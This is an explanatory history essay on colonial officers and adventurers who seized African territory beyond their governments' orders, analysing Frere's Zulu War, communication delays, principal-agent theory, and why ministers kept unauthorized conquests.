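# Frontier officers who exceeded their governments' orders in the Scramble for Africa

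## Who could order a conquest in Africa, and how orders travelled

The Scramble for Africa was the partition of the continent among European powers from about 1880 to the First World War. In 1880 Europeans held Algeria, the settler colonies of the far south, and ports and trading posts, while Africans ruled most of the interior. By 1914 Europeans had taken nearly all of the continent. In West Africa only Liberia escaped, according to Gueye and Boahen in *Initiatives et résistances africaines en afrique occidentale de 1880 à 1914*, a chapter of UNESCO's history of Africa.

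Cabinets in Europe ordered many of these conquests, but army officers, company agents and private adventurers repeatedly took land without orders from any minister, and sometimes against a minister's orders. Their governments usually kept the land. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing who had the right to order a conquest and how long an order took to arrive.

### The chains of command

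In *Inadvertent Expansion*, which covers conquests by great powers since 1816, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson places the authority to take territory with only the head of state or government and the ministers for defence, foreign affairs and the colonies. These leaders divided the work differently from one capital to another.

In London the right to annex territory belonged formally to the Crown, and the cabinet exercised it. Parliament voted the money and questioned ministers, often after the event. Below the cabinet, the Colonial Office directed the governors of colonies and the High Commissioner in southern Africa, while the Foreign Office ran most of the new territories in tropical Africa during the 1890s. The War Office commanded the troops. Two British representatives in the same war could therefore answer to different ministers. In March 1879, during the war against the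 Zulu kingdom, a member of Parliament asked the Colonial Secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, about a despatch (an official letter) from the general in command. Neither Hicks Beach nor the War Secretary had received it. Hicks Beach's reply in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, was that the general would naturally write to the War Secretary "and not to me".

France's formal rules were stricter. Under the constitutional laws of 1875, it could add territory only by an act of parliament, and the president needed the consent of both chambers to declare war. Colonial campaigns seldom began that way. The navy ministry ran the colonies until they got their own ministry in 1894. It sent orders to a governor on the Senegalese coast, who was the superior of a military commander far up the Senegal river. Naval officers administered the Senegal region from 1881, and Gueye and Boahen think it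 unsurprising that France then expanded almost entirely by force, where Britain had made treaties. Further inland, in the colony of French Sudan (mostly today's Mali), the army held control from August 1890. Until a civilian governor took over, the officer who advised Paris on whether a war was necessary was commonly the one who would lead it. History Files' *French Sudan / Sudanese Republic*, a secondary reference site, dates the first civilian governor to 1893, when Paris replaced Colonel Louis Archinard after the cost of his campaigns had climbed.

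The German emperor held authority over the colonies, but his orders needed the chancellor's signature, and in practice the chancellor decided. Until Germany created a separate colonial ministry in 1907, a section of the foreign office handled colonial affairs, so the officials responsible for African claims worked close to those responsible for relations with Britain and France.

Chartered companies complicated the chain of command. A chartered company was a private firm that a state licensed to govern and trade in a territory, with its own directors, treasury and armed men. Britain chartered companies for the Niger, East Africa and the lands north of the Transvaal between 1886 and 1889, and Germany chartered one for East Africa in 1885. The arrangement cost taxpayers little, but a minister's orders to an officer in the field now passed through a board that had shareholders to satisfy. People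 with no official post also claimed territory. The German trader Adolf Lüderitz, one of Anderson's examples, annexed land in what is now Namibia without his government's authorization, and it became Germany's first overseas colony.

### What the terms mean

In political science, a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out with some discretion. Here the principals are the ministers in the metropole, the European home government. The agents are the "men on the spot", the officers, officials and company employees in Africa who acted in a European state's name.

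A fait accompli is an act already carried out, which a superior can only accept or undo. Ratification is a government's later acceptance of territory that it had not ordered anyone to seize. Anderson uses "inadvertent expansion" for the whole sequence, in which an agent takes territory by coercion and without authorization, and the government then keeps it. The seizure alone is unauthorized expansion, whether or not the government ever accepts it.

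Governments also decided whether to ratify the treaties their agents signed, so an agent's signature did not guarantee an African ruler the agreed terms. Around 1880 Captain Joseph Gallieni negotiated a treaty with Ahmadu, ruler of the Tukulor empire between the Senegal and the Niger. It recognized Ahmadu's empire as sovereign, promised that France would not invade, and pledged him four field guns and a thousand rifles. According to Gueye and Boahen, Gallieni had no intention of keeping to these terms, his government never ratified them, and French troops began to invade in 1881.

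A protectorate was a territory whose foreign relations, and in practice much else, a European state claimed to control. The state could make this claim while having little real control. Ahmadu accepted nominal French protection in May 1887 in return for another promise that France would not invade his lands, but in February 1889 French artillery was shelling his fortress at Kundian. Maps of the period marked land as French whether France had signed a treaty there or bombarded it, which is one reason they are a poor guide to who governed what.

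### Exceeding an order

Anderson's definition covers both agents who had no orders and agents who disobeyed theirs. It is too coarse for judging individual officers, because a court martial would treat the two very differently.

Some agents had no instructions about annexing territory. No one in Berlin had told Lüderitz either to annex anything or to refrain, so his government could disown him but could hardly accuse him of disobedience.

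Others had instructions loose enough to stretch, and Sir Bartle Frere, the British High Commissioner in southern Africa, stretched his as far as war. London had sent him out in 1877 to join the region's colonies and republics into a confederation, and he came to see the Zulu kingdom as an obstacle. In the autumn of 1878 Hicks Beach wrote to him, in words recorded in Hansard, that war could be averted with prudence and "a spirit of forbearance and reasonable compromise". This expressed a strong hope for peace but did not forbid war. In December Frere sent the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, an ultimatum that the king could not accept without losing his throne, and British troops invaded on 11 January 1879. The opposition politician Joseph Chamberlain later said in the Commons that Frere had opened hostilities without waiting for the government's assent. Although Frere had set aside his advice, Hicks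 Beach replied, according to Hansard, that he was "not quite prepared to endorse the description".

An officer could also receive a clear order and do the opposite. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who made his name fighting in French Algeria, advised that "One should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them." Anderson quotes him to show that an order which arrived in time could still fail. Open disobedience is hard for historians to prove, because they must show that the order was explicit and that the officer had it before he acted. Whether he had it by then depended on the speed of the post.

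### Ships, cables and runners

Shortly before the Zulu war Hicks Beach told a colleague that he could not restrain Frere. "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," he wrote, in the sentence that Anderson quotes. (He went on to say that he was not sure he could do it with one.)

No cable linked southern Africa to Europe in 1878. A "telegram" from Cape Town travelled on paper by mail steamer to Madeira or to St Vincent in the Cape Verde Islands, and only from there went on by cable. Dates that ministers gave in Parliament show how long three of Frere's messages took.

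| Frere's message | Date on it | In London | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram, partly by steamer | 5 November 1878 | 23 November 1878 | 18 |
| Despatch by mail | 10 December 1878 | about 15 January 1879 | 36 |
| Telegram, partly by steamer | 8 July 1879 | 23 July 1879 | 15 |

The despatch of 10 December reached Hicks Beach about four days after the invasion began, and he answered it on 23 January. If his answer took as long to arrive as the despatch had, Frere read it at the end of February, about eleven weeks after he had written. The telegraph covered only part of the route and did little to speed a reply, which still had to finish the journey by ship. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach was asked why he had not telegraphed Frere in November. He explained that he had already written by post on the 21st, and that a telegram to Madeira would have missed the steamer before the one carrying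 his letter.

Even so, this was quick by older standards. In 1852, by Anderson's figures, sending a message from London to Burma and getting a reply took about four months.

Lack of funding had delayed a telegraph cable to the Cape. In 1876 the Treasury refused to contribute, expecting private firms to lay one unaided. After the Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana on 22 January 1879, the government offered the Eastern Telegraph Company £35,000 a year for twenty years to lay a cable from Durban through Mozambique and Zanzibar to Aden, where it would join the lines to Europe. This figure should be treated with some caution because it comes from a family-history site, Vicky's Ancestral Stories' *The first submarine cable landing at Durban in 1879* (2021). The Spectator reported that by 20 September news was going by cable from Cape Town to Mozambique and then by steamer to Aden,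 and it predicted that the whole line would be working by mid-October. That was probably optimistic, since the engineers' rough logbooks, listed in the National Maritime Museum's catalogue entry *Telegraph Construction And Maintainance Company Limited*, run to 3 December and cover only part of the fourth section.

By about 1880 ministers could reach Cape Town, Durban and Zanzibar by telegraph. This changed the position of officials on the southern and East African coasts almost at once. A second route to the Cape followed. A third, a deep-sea line from Cornwall, opened in 1901, according to *Cape of Good Hope Telegraph Company 1860*, a page on the colony's telegraphs.

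British West Africa got the telegraph later. In July 1885, according to Hansard, a minister told the Commons that a telegraph to the colonies there was "still under consideration at the Treasury". The African Direct Telegraph Company, which the Eastern company set up that year, then ran a cable from St Vincent to Bathurst in the Gambia and on to Freetown, Accra, Lagos, Brass and Bonny, the last three in today's Nigeria. EAUMF's *Overland Telegraph arrives at the Gold Coast* lists the stations and dates the arrival of an overland line on the Gold Coast to May 1887. Charts in the National Maritime Museum's *Cables laid from Bathurst to Bonny* date the cables to 1886. So by 1890 a governor in any of these ports could ask London a question and get an answer within days, provided London chose to reply. German officials in Cameroon, a colony since 1884, had no such line until 1893, the date the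 National Maritime Museum's *Bonny* gives for the cable from Bonny.

Nearly all of these stations stood on the sea, and the conquests of the 1890s took place inland. Even on the coast, a telegram might have to finish its journey by post. The Royal Philatelic Society London's *Sierra Leone to 1961* (2016) describes one sent from Berne, Switzerland, to Freetown on 9 May 1896, which the post office there forwarded by registered post to Sherbro, further down the coast. The book adds that the colony's interior had no telegraph until the railway came in the early twentieth century. Elsewhere, by 1900, the French army had strung a line behind its forts on the upper Senegal, and the British were building one inland from Mombasa along the Uganda railway. Cable breaks also put sections of the West African line out of use for a week or more at a time in the 1890s.

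Beyond the last telegraph station, messages travelled by runner, camel or river boat. An officer thirty days' march from the telegraph could expect to wait at least two months for a ruling, even if the minister replied the same day. Before the railway, caravans took roughly three months from Mombasa to Uganda. Mail runners were faster, but at caravan speed a message to the coast and its reply took about half a year.

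Whether an officer could fairly say he was too far away to ask therefore depends on when and where he was serving. It is a fair defence for an officer near Lake Chad in 1899, but hardly one for an officer stationed at Accra in 1890.

### Who told the capital what was happening

Even with a faster line, the same officials wrote the messages. In his despatch of 10 December 1878, recorded in Hansard, Frere disputed the government's hope of peace. He wrote that he was not aware of any information on the subject that had reached London except through him, and that his own submissions over the past twelve months gave little ground for expecting to avoid a war.

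Historians of other empires have found the same thing. Anderson quotes one who wrote that the real power of Russian officers in Central Asia lay in their "monopoly of information". In southern Africa, officers did not fully control the news. John Colenso, the Bishop of Natal, campaigned against the official picture of the Zulus. Newspapers had their own arrangements for collecting news at Madeira and St Vincent, and Hansard records a member of Parliament asking in March 1879 why ministers could not do as well, since the *Daily Telegraph* had already printed a list of the killed and wounded. When an officer was far inland, with no bishop or correspondent nearby, ministers had much less to check his account against.

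The surviving records are plentiful on what passed between offices. Britain printed many dated despatches for Parliament, and The National Archives' *African Direct Telegraph Co Ltd* shows that the cable company's minutes and contracts also survive. These papers are good evidence of when an order left and when it arrived. They are weaker evidence of what a minister told an officer privately before he sailed. For events on the frontier, they rely heavily on the account of the officer himself, who had the most reason to slant it.

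African testimony often survives only where a European official filed it. When the French wanted to build a railway across the kingdom of Kayor, its ruler, Latjor, wrote to the governor of Senegal that he would oppose it with all his strength as long as he lived. His letter is among the governors' letters to their ministers, which Gueye and Boahen cite from the French overseas archives. French troops and their allies killed him in October 1886, and the governor's report to Paris is in the same series.

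## Why distant governments could not restrain their agents

Slow mail let an officer act before his government could answer him, but it does not explain why he would want to do something his government would not have ordered. Anderson draws on the economics of delegation to argue in *Inadvertent Expansion* that an agent is likely to take territory on his own account only when he both knows more than his principal about what is happening and wants something different.

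An agent who knows more than the minister, or whose aims differ from the minister's, does limited harm unless both are true. If the agent knows more but shares the minister's aims, he will do roughly what the minister would have done with the same knowledge. If their aims differ but the minister can see what the agent is doing, the minister can step in.

Anderson attributes most of the difference in aims to the positions that ministers and agents held. A minister had to think about the whole empire, rival powers and politics at home, so trouble on one African border seemed small and abstract. It seemed urgent to the man on the spot, who was responsible for little else. Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, explained the frontier view to Queen Victoria in 1843, after British forces had conquered Sind (now in southern Pakistan) without London's authorization. He wrote that a balance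 among several states kept the peace in Europe, but the British had destroyed every balance in India and had to stay supreme there, so "the least appearance of weakness or of hesitation" would unite everyone against them. A governor who reasons like this will find it hard to wait for instructions. Some agents also had private motives, such as promotion.

### Frere's war with the Zulus

Sir Bartle Frere reasoned much as Ellenborough had. In August 1878 he told the Colonial Secretary, Hicks Beach, that Britain must be "master" up to the Portuguese frontier on both coasts, and that all its difficulties in the region came from trying to evade this responsibility. *The Life of Sir Bartle Frere*, a sympathetic biography, prints the letter. Ministers in London were more worried about Russia, which seemed to threaten Constantinople and Afghanistan. The BBC's *Zulu the True Story* quotes a letter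 Hicks Beach sent Frere that November: "We cannot now have a Zulu war."

Hicks Beach was late in expressing disagreement. According to the biography, he had not hinted at any since taking office, and in July he had been pleased to hear that troops were moving to Natal, the British colony on the Zulu border. The first sign of doubt was a telegram dated 12 October, which reached Frere on 4 November. The biographer admired Frere and so had reason to blame the minister, but Frere's critics said much the same. Lord Lansdowne, who moved a vote of censure in the House of Lords in March 1879, complained that the government had acknowledged Frere's alarming despatches almost without comment. According to Hansard, he said that the High Commissioner had a policy and the government had none. Frere and his ministers seem to have disagreed more about when Britain should dominate the Zulus than about whether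 it should. In December, Frere told Hicks Beach that he had "taken the wolf by the ears" long before anyone suggested that the moment was a bad one.

Frere also controlled much of what London knew. In *The Agency Problem of Empire*, an unpublished working paper on colonial governors, the economist Joshua Hill writes that Frere and Sir Theophilus Shepstone, the administrator of the newly annexed Transvaal, falsified their reports. They described a Zulu king with a large standing army who was about to attack Natal. According to Hill, the king's army was closer to a militia, and he had shown Natal no hostility.

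It may be too strong to say that Frere falsified his reports. His private letters were as alarmed as his despatches, which suggests that he believed much of what he reported. The evidence against him is clearer on the size of his own army. He had asked for reinforcements four times in September, and London had refused them. On 10 December he admitted that his force was "not as large as we thought necessary". After the defeat at Isandlwana he wrote that there had been no reason to think it too small. Lansdowne read both passages to the Lords.

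Frere also kept the decision in his own hands by the way he delivered his ultimatum. By June 1878 he had a commission's award on a long land dispute between the Zulus and the Transvaal Boers. Much of it favoured the Zulus. He withheld it for about six months, then presented it with a list of demands that included disbanding the Zulu army and accepting a British official at the king's court. According to Lansdowne, Shepstone and Sir Henry Bulwer, the lieutenant-governor of Natal, had both warned him that Cetshwayo would refuse.

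Zulu envoys heard the terms on 11 December, and British troops crossed the border 31 days later. Judging by that autumn's telegrams, sending a question to London and getting an answer took about 41 days, longer than the deadline Frere had set. According to The Spectator's summary, he later explained that delaying more than a few weeks would have lost the favourable season for a campaign.

If Hicks Beach's November letter travelled as fast as Frere's own December despatch, it would have reached Frere between 7 December and 5 January. That was probably too late to prevent the ultimatum, but early enough for him to hold the troops at the border.

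Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take bigger risks when somebody else will bear most of the losses. The war killed thousands of Zulus. It also cost the British government £4.9 million by Hill's figure, more than twice the value of the Cape's imports from Britain in 1871. Frere bore none of these losses, but he did risk his career and seems to have known it. On the day the ultimatum was ready, he told his secretary that if anything went wrong, London would recall him and make him the scapegoat, though the secretary reported this only after much of it had come true. An agent who expects to suffer for a failure can therefore still take too many risks, because he stands to lose much less than his government does.

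### Screening, sanctions and monitoring

In theory, a principal can control an agent in three ways. He can screen candidates for obedience, reward obedience and punish disobedience, or monitor what the agent does.

Anderson's case against screening is that an empire had a great many posts to fill, many of them remote and without prestige, and few suitable people wanted them. This was surely true of small forts in the interior, but it does not fit Frere, a former governor of Bombay whom ministers knew well. In 1873 an earlier government had sent him to Zanzibar, where he gave the sultan a choice between signing a treaty and facing a bombardment. A government supporter recalled this in the Commons on 28 March 1879 (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*), and argued that South Africa needed a High Commissioner who was "not afraid of responsibility" and that Frere's fault was a virtue carried too far. Careful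 screening would not have kept such a man out, because London wanted people who would act alone in an emergency, and they were also more likely to decide that an emergency existed.

Sanctions failed mainly for political reasons, in Anderson's view, because the public and the elite tended to rally behind the agent. Frere, for example, kept his post despite a severe rebuke. On 6 March 1879 ministers told him not to annex Zululand without orders. On 19 March Hicks Beach signed a despatch saying that he could find no evidence of the "urgent necessity" that might have excused Frere for acting without approval. The Spectator remarked that an agent of such rank had seldom received a rebuke like this without also being recalled. Frere's defender in the Commons said that this was the worst possible moment to remove a governor from South Africa. The argument had some merit, though Frere himself had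 created the situation. In July he was still in Cape Town, and Hansard records his telegram congratulating the government on its victory at Ulundi, the Zulu capital. London recalled him only in 1880, after a change of government. After the war Britain split Zululand among thirteen chiefs, and it did not annex the kingdom until 1887.

A government could also make dismissal hurt more by paying its agents more than they could earn elsewhere, which economists call an efficiency wage. Hill works out how large the penalty would be. Suppose a governor earns B pounds a year above his next best job, expects to serve n more years, and would go on drawing his salary for x years before his dismissal caught up with him. With a sign in Hill's formula corrected, dismissal costs him

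F = B × [a(n) − a(x)], where a(t) = (1 − (1 + i)^−t) / i

Here a(t) is the value today of one pound a year for t years at interest rate i. Faster communication shortens x, which raises the penalty. A government with a telegraph could therefore pay a smaller premium and deter its governors just as well.

Hill used 2,581 records of British governors' pay between 1864 and 1910 to test whether salaries were cut after the telegraph reached a colony. The estimated fall was about £34, with a standard error of £30, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. He concludes that the Colonial Office was not using pay in this way.

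Hill's telegraph result is weaker evidence than he suggests. With a premium of £1,000 a year, ten years of expected service and interest at 5 per cent, instant dismissal would cost a governor £7,722, and dismissal after three months £7,479. The telegraph would therefore have justified cutting his pay by only about £31 a year, far too little for Hill's data to detect. Hill's finding that governors in the deadliest colonies earned less on average than the others is harder to explain away, because they could expect the fewest years of salary and so should have needed the largest premium.

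The same calculations suggest that slow mail did little to weaken the threat of dismissal. The few extra months of salary a governor could collect because of the delay mattered much less to him than the chance that his government would never dismiss him.

Private companies used a harsher method to control their agents. The Royal African Company, which traded in slaves in the seventeenth century, had people pledge money as a guarantee against an agent's misconduct, often as much as ten times his yearly pay. Hill doubts that the Colonial Office could have done the same, because many of its recruits were younger sons with little cash.

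Anderson argues that monitoring an agent on the frontier was so expensive that it was effectively impossible. Any inspectors sent out would have needed monitoring too. London did have a second source in Bulwer, who was more cautious than Frere and dealt with the Colonial Office from Natal until Frere arrived there in September 1878. Bulwer might have been a useful check, but Frere worked step by step to win him over, and Bulwer eventually insisted on adding his own signature to the ultimatum.

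Hill thinks that settlers gave the Colonial Office a better way to monitor governors. When it granted a colony "responsible government", elected local politicians took control of domestic affairs, and they had their own reasons to watch the governor. Nova Scotia received responsible government in 1848 and the Cape in 1872. This may have kept governors from wasting money or neglecting their work, but it did little to stop frontier wars. Natal had no such government until 1893. Laband, in *The Direction of the Whole of the Forces Available*, describes how Frere, the High Commissioner, replaced the Cape ministry in 1878 with a more compliant one so that he could control both the imperial and the colonial troops in an earlier frontier war. Settlers also had less reason than London to object to a conquest, since they might get land from it and the British taxpayer would pay for most of the fighting.

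### Why one frontier and not another

All this explains how an agent could get away with a conquest. It does less to explain why he would attempt one on a particular border in a particular year, when dozens of other governors had the same freedom and attempted none. Historians of the British Empire had debated that question for decades before Anderson, who cites several of them as forerunners.

London repeatedly told its governors in India, Malaya and South Africa to save money and avoid new territory. In his 1960 account of the "turbulent frontier", John Galbraith argued that disorder across the border drew them over it anyway, and that each annexation gave them a new border with fresh disorder beyond it. If he is right, expansion should come in short steps, each next to land already held, and the value of the land should matter little.

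David Fieldhouse's theory of "sub-imperialism", from *Economics and Empire* (1973), traces expansion to the colony instead of its neighbours. Colonists wanted land, labour and trade, and used their own government to get them. If this is right, a peaceful neighbour with good pasture would have been in danger, while a violent one with nothing to offer might have been left alone. There should also have been little expansion of this kind where no colony already existed.

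In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher gave ministers a larger role. They argued that British governments preferred influence to direct rule, and that influence depended on local partners. When those partners lost control, as in Egypt before the British occupation of 1882, ministers themselves intervened, often to protect the route to India. If they were right, conquests should follow local political collapses and cluster near places that mattered to British strategy. Theirs is the only one of these accounts that does not depend on officers disobeying orders.

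John Darwin argued in 1997 that what mattered most was the "bridgehead", the traders, missionaries, settlers and officials through whom Britain was already present in a region. Some bridgeheads could raise money and men locally and had influential friends in Britain, while others had neither advantage. Two equally disorderly borders could therefore have different fates, depending on who could influence Parliament and the press.

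The Zulu War partly supports Galbraith. Britain inherited the Boers' boundary quarrel when it annexed the Transvaal in 1877, so one expansion did lead to the next. But the disorder was slight. In one of the outrages Frere complained of, Zulus stopped two engineers near the border and, by Lansdowne's account, took their pipes and handkerchiefs. Hill thinks it quite possible that Frere was responding to settlers who hoped for cheap land, which would support Fieldhouse's emphasis on colonists. Darwin's approach helps explain why Frere, who was so well connected, kept his post. The war fits Robinson and Gallagher's account least well because ministers were trying to postpone it, although the confederation plan that had brought Frere to Africa was the ministers' own.

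### Private adventurers and disobedient armies

Some of the people who took African land were hardly agents of any government. Berlin had never employed the trader Lüderitz, so it could not restrain him by refusing him an appointment or stopping his salary. Anderson concedes in a note that when private citizens act without government support, the problem is less delegation than usurpation of the state's authority. He puts the German claims in East Africa in this group. Moral hazard remains in such cases, since an adventurer can still hope that his government will rescue him, but the three remedies mostly do not work. The government is left with the power to refuse the territory, or to refuse the charter or protection that would make it worth having.

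The theory is also harder to apply where a government had fast communications and still lost control. Anderson's clearest example comes from outside Africa. In September 1931 officers of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, set off an explosion on a railway they were guarding, blamed Chinese troops and began to conquer the region. The government in Tokyo had heard rumours of a plot for weeks. On 15 September the foreign minister received a telegram from his consul in Mukden, the main city, warning that the army was assembling troops and munitions. That same day the war ministry sent a general to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters cabled the conspirators that the general was coming, and they brought the attack forward from the 27th to the 18th. When the general arrived, one of the conspirators took him out to dinner, where he drank until he passed out.

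By three o'clock the next afternoon the army held Mukden and Changchun, a city well to the north. The cabinet had met that morning and decided to contain the fighting, but its orders did not go out until six that evening.

Anderson explains this partly by the army's advantage in information. The army did have this advantage, since Japanese consulates in Manchuria were thinly staffed and often relied on it for news. But the warning had reached Tokyo in time, and the cabinet lacked the power to make soldiers obey. Under the constitution of 1889, the armed forces came under the emperor, not the cabinet, and staff officers in the field claimed a traditional right to plan operations without civilian interference. An army or navy minister could also bring down a government by resigning. Anderson's broader claim, that unauthorized conquest is more likely wherever the capital's control is weak, fits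 cases like this better than the narrower claim about information.

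## Why governments kept conquests they had not ordered

By March 1932 the Japanese government had decided to keep Manchuria, although its leaders had at first feared how other powers would react. The government's weak control over the army explains how the army could take the region, but a government can still hand territory back. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson treats the decision to keep territory as a separate step. He observes that leaders often found arguments for keeping a territory that they would hardly have made for acquiring it, and he thinks the conquest itself had changed the choice they faced.

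### Pressures to accept

A territory cost money to acquire and more to govern afterwards. By the time ministers heard of a conquest, their agent had often already spent most or all of the money and lives needed to acquire the territory, and refusing it would not bring them back. Economists call such spending a sunk cost.

In standard economics, sunk costs should not affect a decision. Anderson acknowledges this in a note to *Inadvertent Expansion* and cites work that finds exceptions. His argument seems to combine two claims. One is that a territory costs less once it has been conquered, because only the cost of governing it remains. This reasoning ignores the sunk cost, so it is consistent with the standard view. The other is that ministers felt that giving up the land would waste what the army had sacrificed to take it, which is a mistake on the standard view. The political scientist Jeffrey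 Taliaferro puts more weight on feelings like this. He suggests that great powers keep investing in failed ventures in distant regions because senior officials refuse to accept losses of power, status or prestige.

Domestic politics also pushed ministers to keep conquests. Agents had supporters at home, in the opposition as much as in colonial circles, who shielded them from punishment and made their conquests hard to give up. A minister might give way merely because he expected an outcry. But the outcry did not always come, and the public could also oppose a conquest. In 1835 the Colonial Secretary, Lord Glenelg, gave up the Transkei, a region of South Africa that his agents had claimed, partly because it seemed worthless and partly because the treatment of its people had revolted the British public.

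National honour mattered mainly because leaders feared backing down. Even those who saw no glory in a new territory could think it humiliating to leave. After an explorer annexed the Amur basin in 1850 without orders, Tsar Nicholas I remarked, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered." Colonial powers also worried that weakness in one place would encourage revolt in another. Anderson cites research suggesting that leaders worry too much about their reputation, but even a mistaken fear could lead a government to keep a conquest.

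### The risk of a wider conflict

In 1881 Russia gave up the Ili region, which a general had claimed without authorization, after occupying it for nearly ten years. Honour and domestic pressure both favoured staying, according to *Inadvertent Expansion*, but the government feared a war with China.

Anderson uses the term geopolitical risk for the danger that keeping a territory might bring economic isolation, war with a regional power, or a crisis with another great power. He thinks this risk was the main factor in whether a government kept an unauthorized conquest. For example, the German government accepted the adventurer Carl Peters's first claims in East Africa but gave up his later ones when they threatened a conflict with Britain.

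Governments have often run such risks for territory they set out to take. Anderson attributes the difference to preparation. A government that plans a conquest can choose the place and time, reassure its rivals and get its army ready. When an officer acts without orders, ministers face a dispute they had no chance to prepare for.

Tonkin, now northern Vietnam, is a useful comparison because French officers seized the same territory twice, and Paris kept it only the second time. François Garnier seized it without authorization in 1873. After his death, Paris returned it to the Vietnamese authorities, worried about Germany and Britain. Henri Rivière seized it again in 1882, and Paris kept it, expecting little danger, but France was soon at war with China.

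The second seizure is a problem for the theory. Anderson defines geopolitical risk as an objective condition that most leaders assess correctly most of the time, yet he counts Tonkin as support because French leaders *expected* little risk. The theory is more convincing as a claim about what leaders believed, but that claim is harder to test, because a historian who knows that a government kept a territory may be tempted to conclude that it thought the risk was small.

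Some refusals do not fit either, such as the Transkei and Captain Gallieni's annexation treaty of 1881, which Paris rejected because of its terms. An earlier article, *Push and Pull on the Periphery* (Anderson 2022), has a looser condition in its summary, that leaders had "little fear of high costs". This would also account for the refusal of a territory that was simply too expensive to govern.

### A worked example

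An example with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, shows how these forces combine. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to a government. Taking it costs 6, governing it will cost 7, and the risk of trouble with another power counts as a loss of 2. Once an officer has seized it, giving it up would lose ministers 3 in support and prestige.

Ordering the conquest would yield 10 − 6 − 7 − 2 = −5, while leaving the territory alone yields 0, so a sensible government would not order it. If an officer takes the territory anyway, the 6 is lost whatever ministers decide. From that point on, keeping the territory yields 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 and refusing it yields −3, so they keep it.

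| Risk | Ordering the conquest | Keeping it once taken | Refusing it once taken | Decision once taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 1 | −3 | Keep |
| 5 | −8 | −2 | −3 | Keep, with regret |
| 8 | −11 | −5 | −3 | Refuse |

At a risk of 5, ministers would rather not have the territory, but they keep it because giving it up would be slightly worse. At a risk of 8, they refuse to keep it.

A government will order a conquest only if the territory is worth more than the cost of acquiring and governing it, plus the risk. Once an officer has taken the territory, the cost of acquiring it has already been spent, and giving it up would do the government political damage. The government may therefore keep a territory that it would never have ordered anyone to conquer.

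The two parts of that gap explain different decisions. If refusing the territory carried no political penalty, ministers would still keep it at a risk of 2, because keeping it would be worth 1 and refusing it 0. The sunk cost of the conquest is therefore enough to explain why they keep land that was not worth taking, but the political penalty is needed to explain why they keep land they would rather not have.

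The ministers' decision also depends on when they hear of the campaign. Suppose the risk is 4 and they hear when the officer has spent only half of the 6. Going on would yield 10 − 3 − 7 − 4 = −4, which is worse than the −3 from stopping, so they stop the campaign. If they hear only after he has finished, keeping the territory yields −1, so they accept it. An officer can therefore change their decision by delaying his report until the fighting is over, even if the report is truthful.

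The officer could also exaggerate the territory's value. Suppose it is worth only 5, and the risk is 2 again. Ministers who knew this would refuse the territory, since keeping it yields −4. If the officer persuades them that it is worth 10, they keep it. Ministers often had to rely on the officer for their estimate of the territory's value, as London relied on Frere for news of the Zulus.

### Rhodes and the sons of influential families

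Agents could also make it more politically damaging for ministers to refuse a territory. They organized press campaigns and speaking tours, published pamphlets, and lobbied members of the government. In their letters home they warned that local people respected only force, that the other powers were watching, or that the honour of the flag was at stake. In the worked example, ministers refuse the territory at a risk of 8, but they would keep it if an agent raised the political damage of refusing from 3 to 6.

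Anderson's example is Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate who ran the British South Africa Company under a royal charter. In 1890 the company sent an armed column to occupy Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe. Lobengula, king of the neighbouring Ndebele, claimed authority over the region and might have attacked the column. Anderson writes that Rhodes recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel more pressure to step in if they needed help.

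The story rests on a weak source. *Crown and Charter* (Galbraith, 1974), a history of the company's early years, traces it to the recollections of Frank Johnson, the contractor who recruited the men. Johnson said many years later that he had picked them at Rhodes's request, because their fathers would press the imperial government to save them. Galbraith finds his memory unreliable on other points. For example, Johnson claimed that an earlier plan to attack the Ndebele had collapsed because his partner, while drunk, revealed it to a missionary, but the missionary was already part of the plot.

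There is better evidence for who was in the column than for the motive. Galbraith confirms that it included members of leading families, but they came from the Cape Colony, and most of the men thought of themselves as South Africans. Their fathers could still have been useful to Rhodes. Galbraith also notes that London listened to a self-governing colony, though it could ignore a missionary's appeals. Lobengula did not attack in 1890, so we don't know how hard the fathers would have pushed.

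The company also promised each volunteer fifteen mining claims and 1,500 morgen of land, roughly 3,000 acres. It had no land to give, because its concession from Lobengula covered only minerals. Its administrator still had instructions to let the men mark out farms and to give them provisional titles if they pressed him. A government that later withdrew would have disappointed armed settlers who believed they owned farms, as well as their relatives in the Cape.

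### The officer's gamble

An officer deciding whether to act had to guess what his government would do afterwards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he gains 10 in promotion and fame if it accepts his conquest, loses 5 if it refuses, and gets 0 if he does nothing. If *p* is the probability of acceptance, his average gain from acting is

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is positive when *p* is greater than one third, so he can think refusal more likely than acceptance and still do better, on average, by going ahead.

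Harsher penalties have a limited effect if they apply only when the government refuses the territory. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 moves the threshold from one third to one half. An officer who thinks his government accepts nine conquests in ten would be deterred only by a penalty of more than 90, because he expects to incur it in just one attempt in ten.

Some agents were also protected against financial loss. When Rhodes added a large police escort to the Mashonaland column, Johnson objected that it would probably provoke a war. According to Galbraith, Johnson then insisted that the company cover any losses he suffered as a result, and he went ahead.

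### Why ministers could not simply promise to refuse

If officers were certain that their government would refuse every unauthorized conquest, none would gain by acting, and the government in the worked example would get 0 instead of −5. But once an officer has taken the territory at a risk of 2, the government gets 1 by keeping it and −3 by refusing it, so carrying out its threat to refuse would leave it 4 worse off. An officer who understands this has no reason to believe the threat, however firmly ministers make it.

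Game theorists call this a commitment problem. A government would do better if it could bind itself in advance to refuse conquests it had not ordered, but each time an officer makes one, it has a good reason to accept it. The next officer then expects his conquest to be accepted too.

Ministers who looked further ahead might still refuse a conquest. In the example, refusal leaves the government 4 worse off than acceptance, while each further conquest of the same kind would leave it 5 worse off. A refusal that prevented even one of them would therefore leave the government better off overall. But the minister who refused would face angry newspapers at once, and the benefit might go to his successor. Anderson recognizes that governments wanted to reassert control over their agents, but he finds this wish often "pales" beside domestic pressure and concerns about honour.

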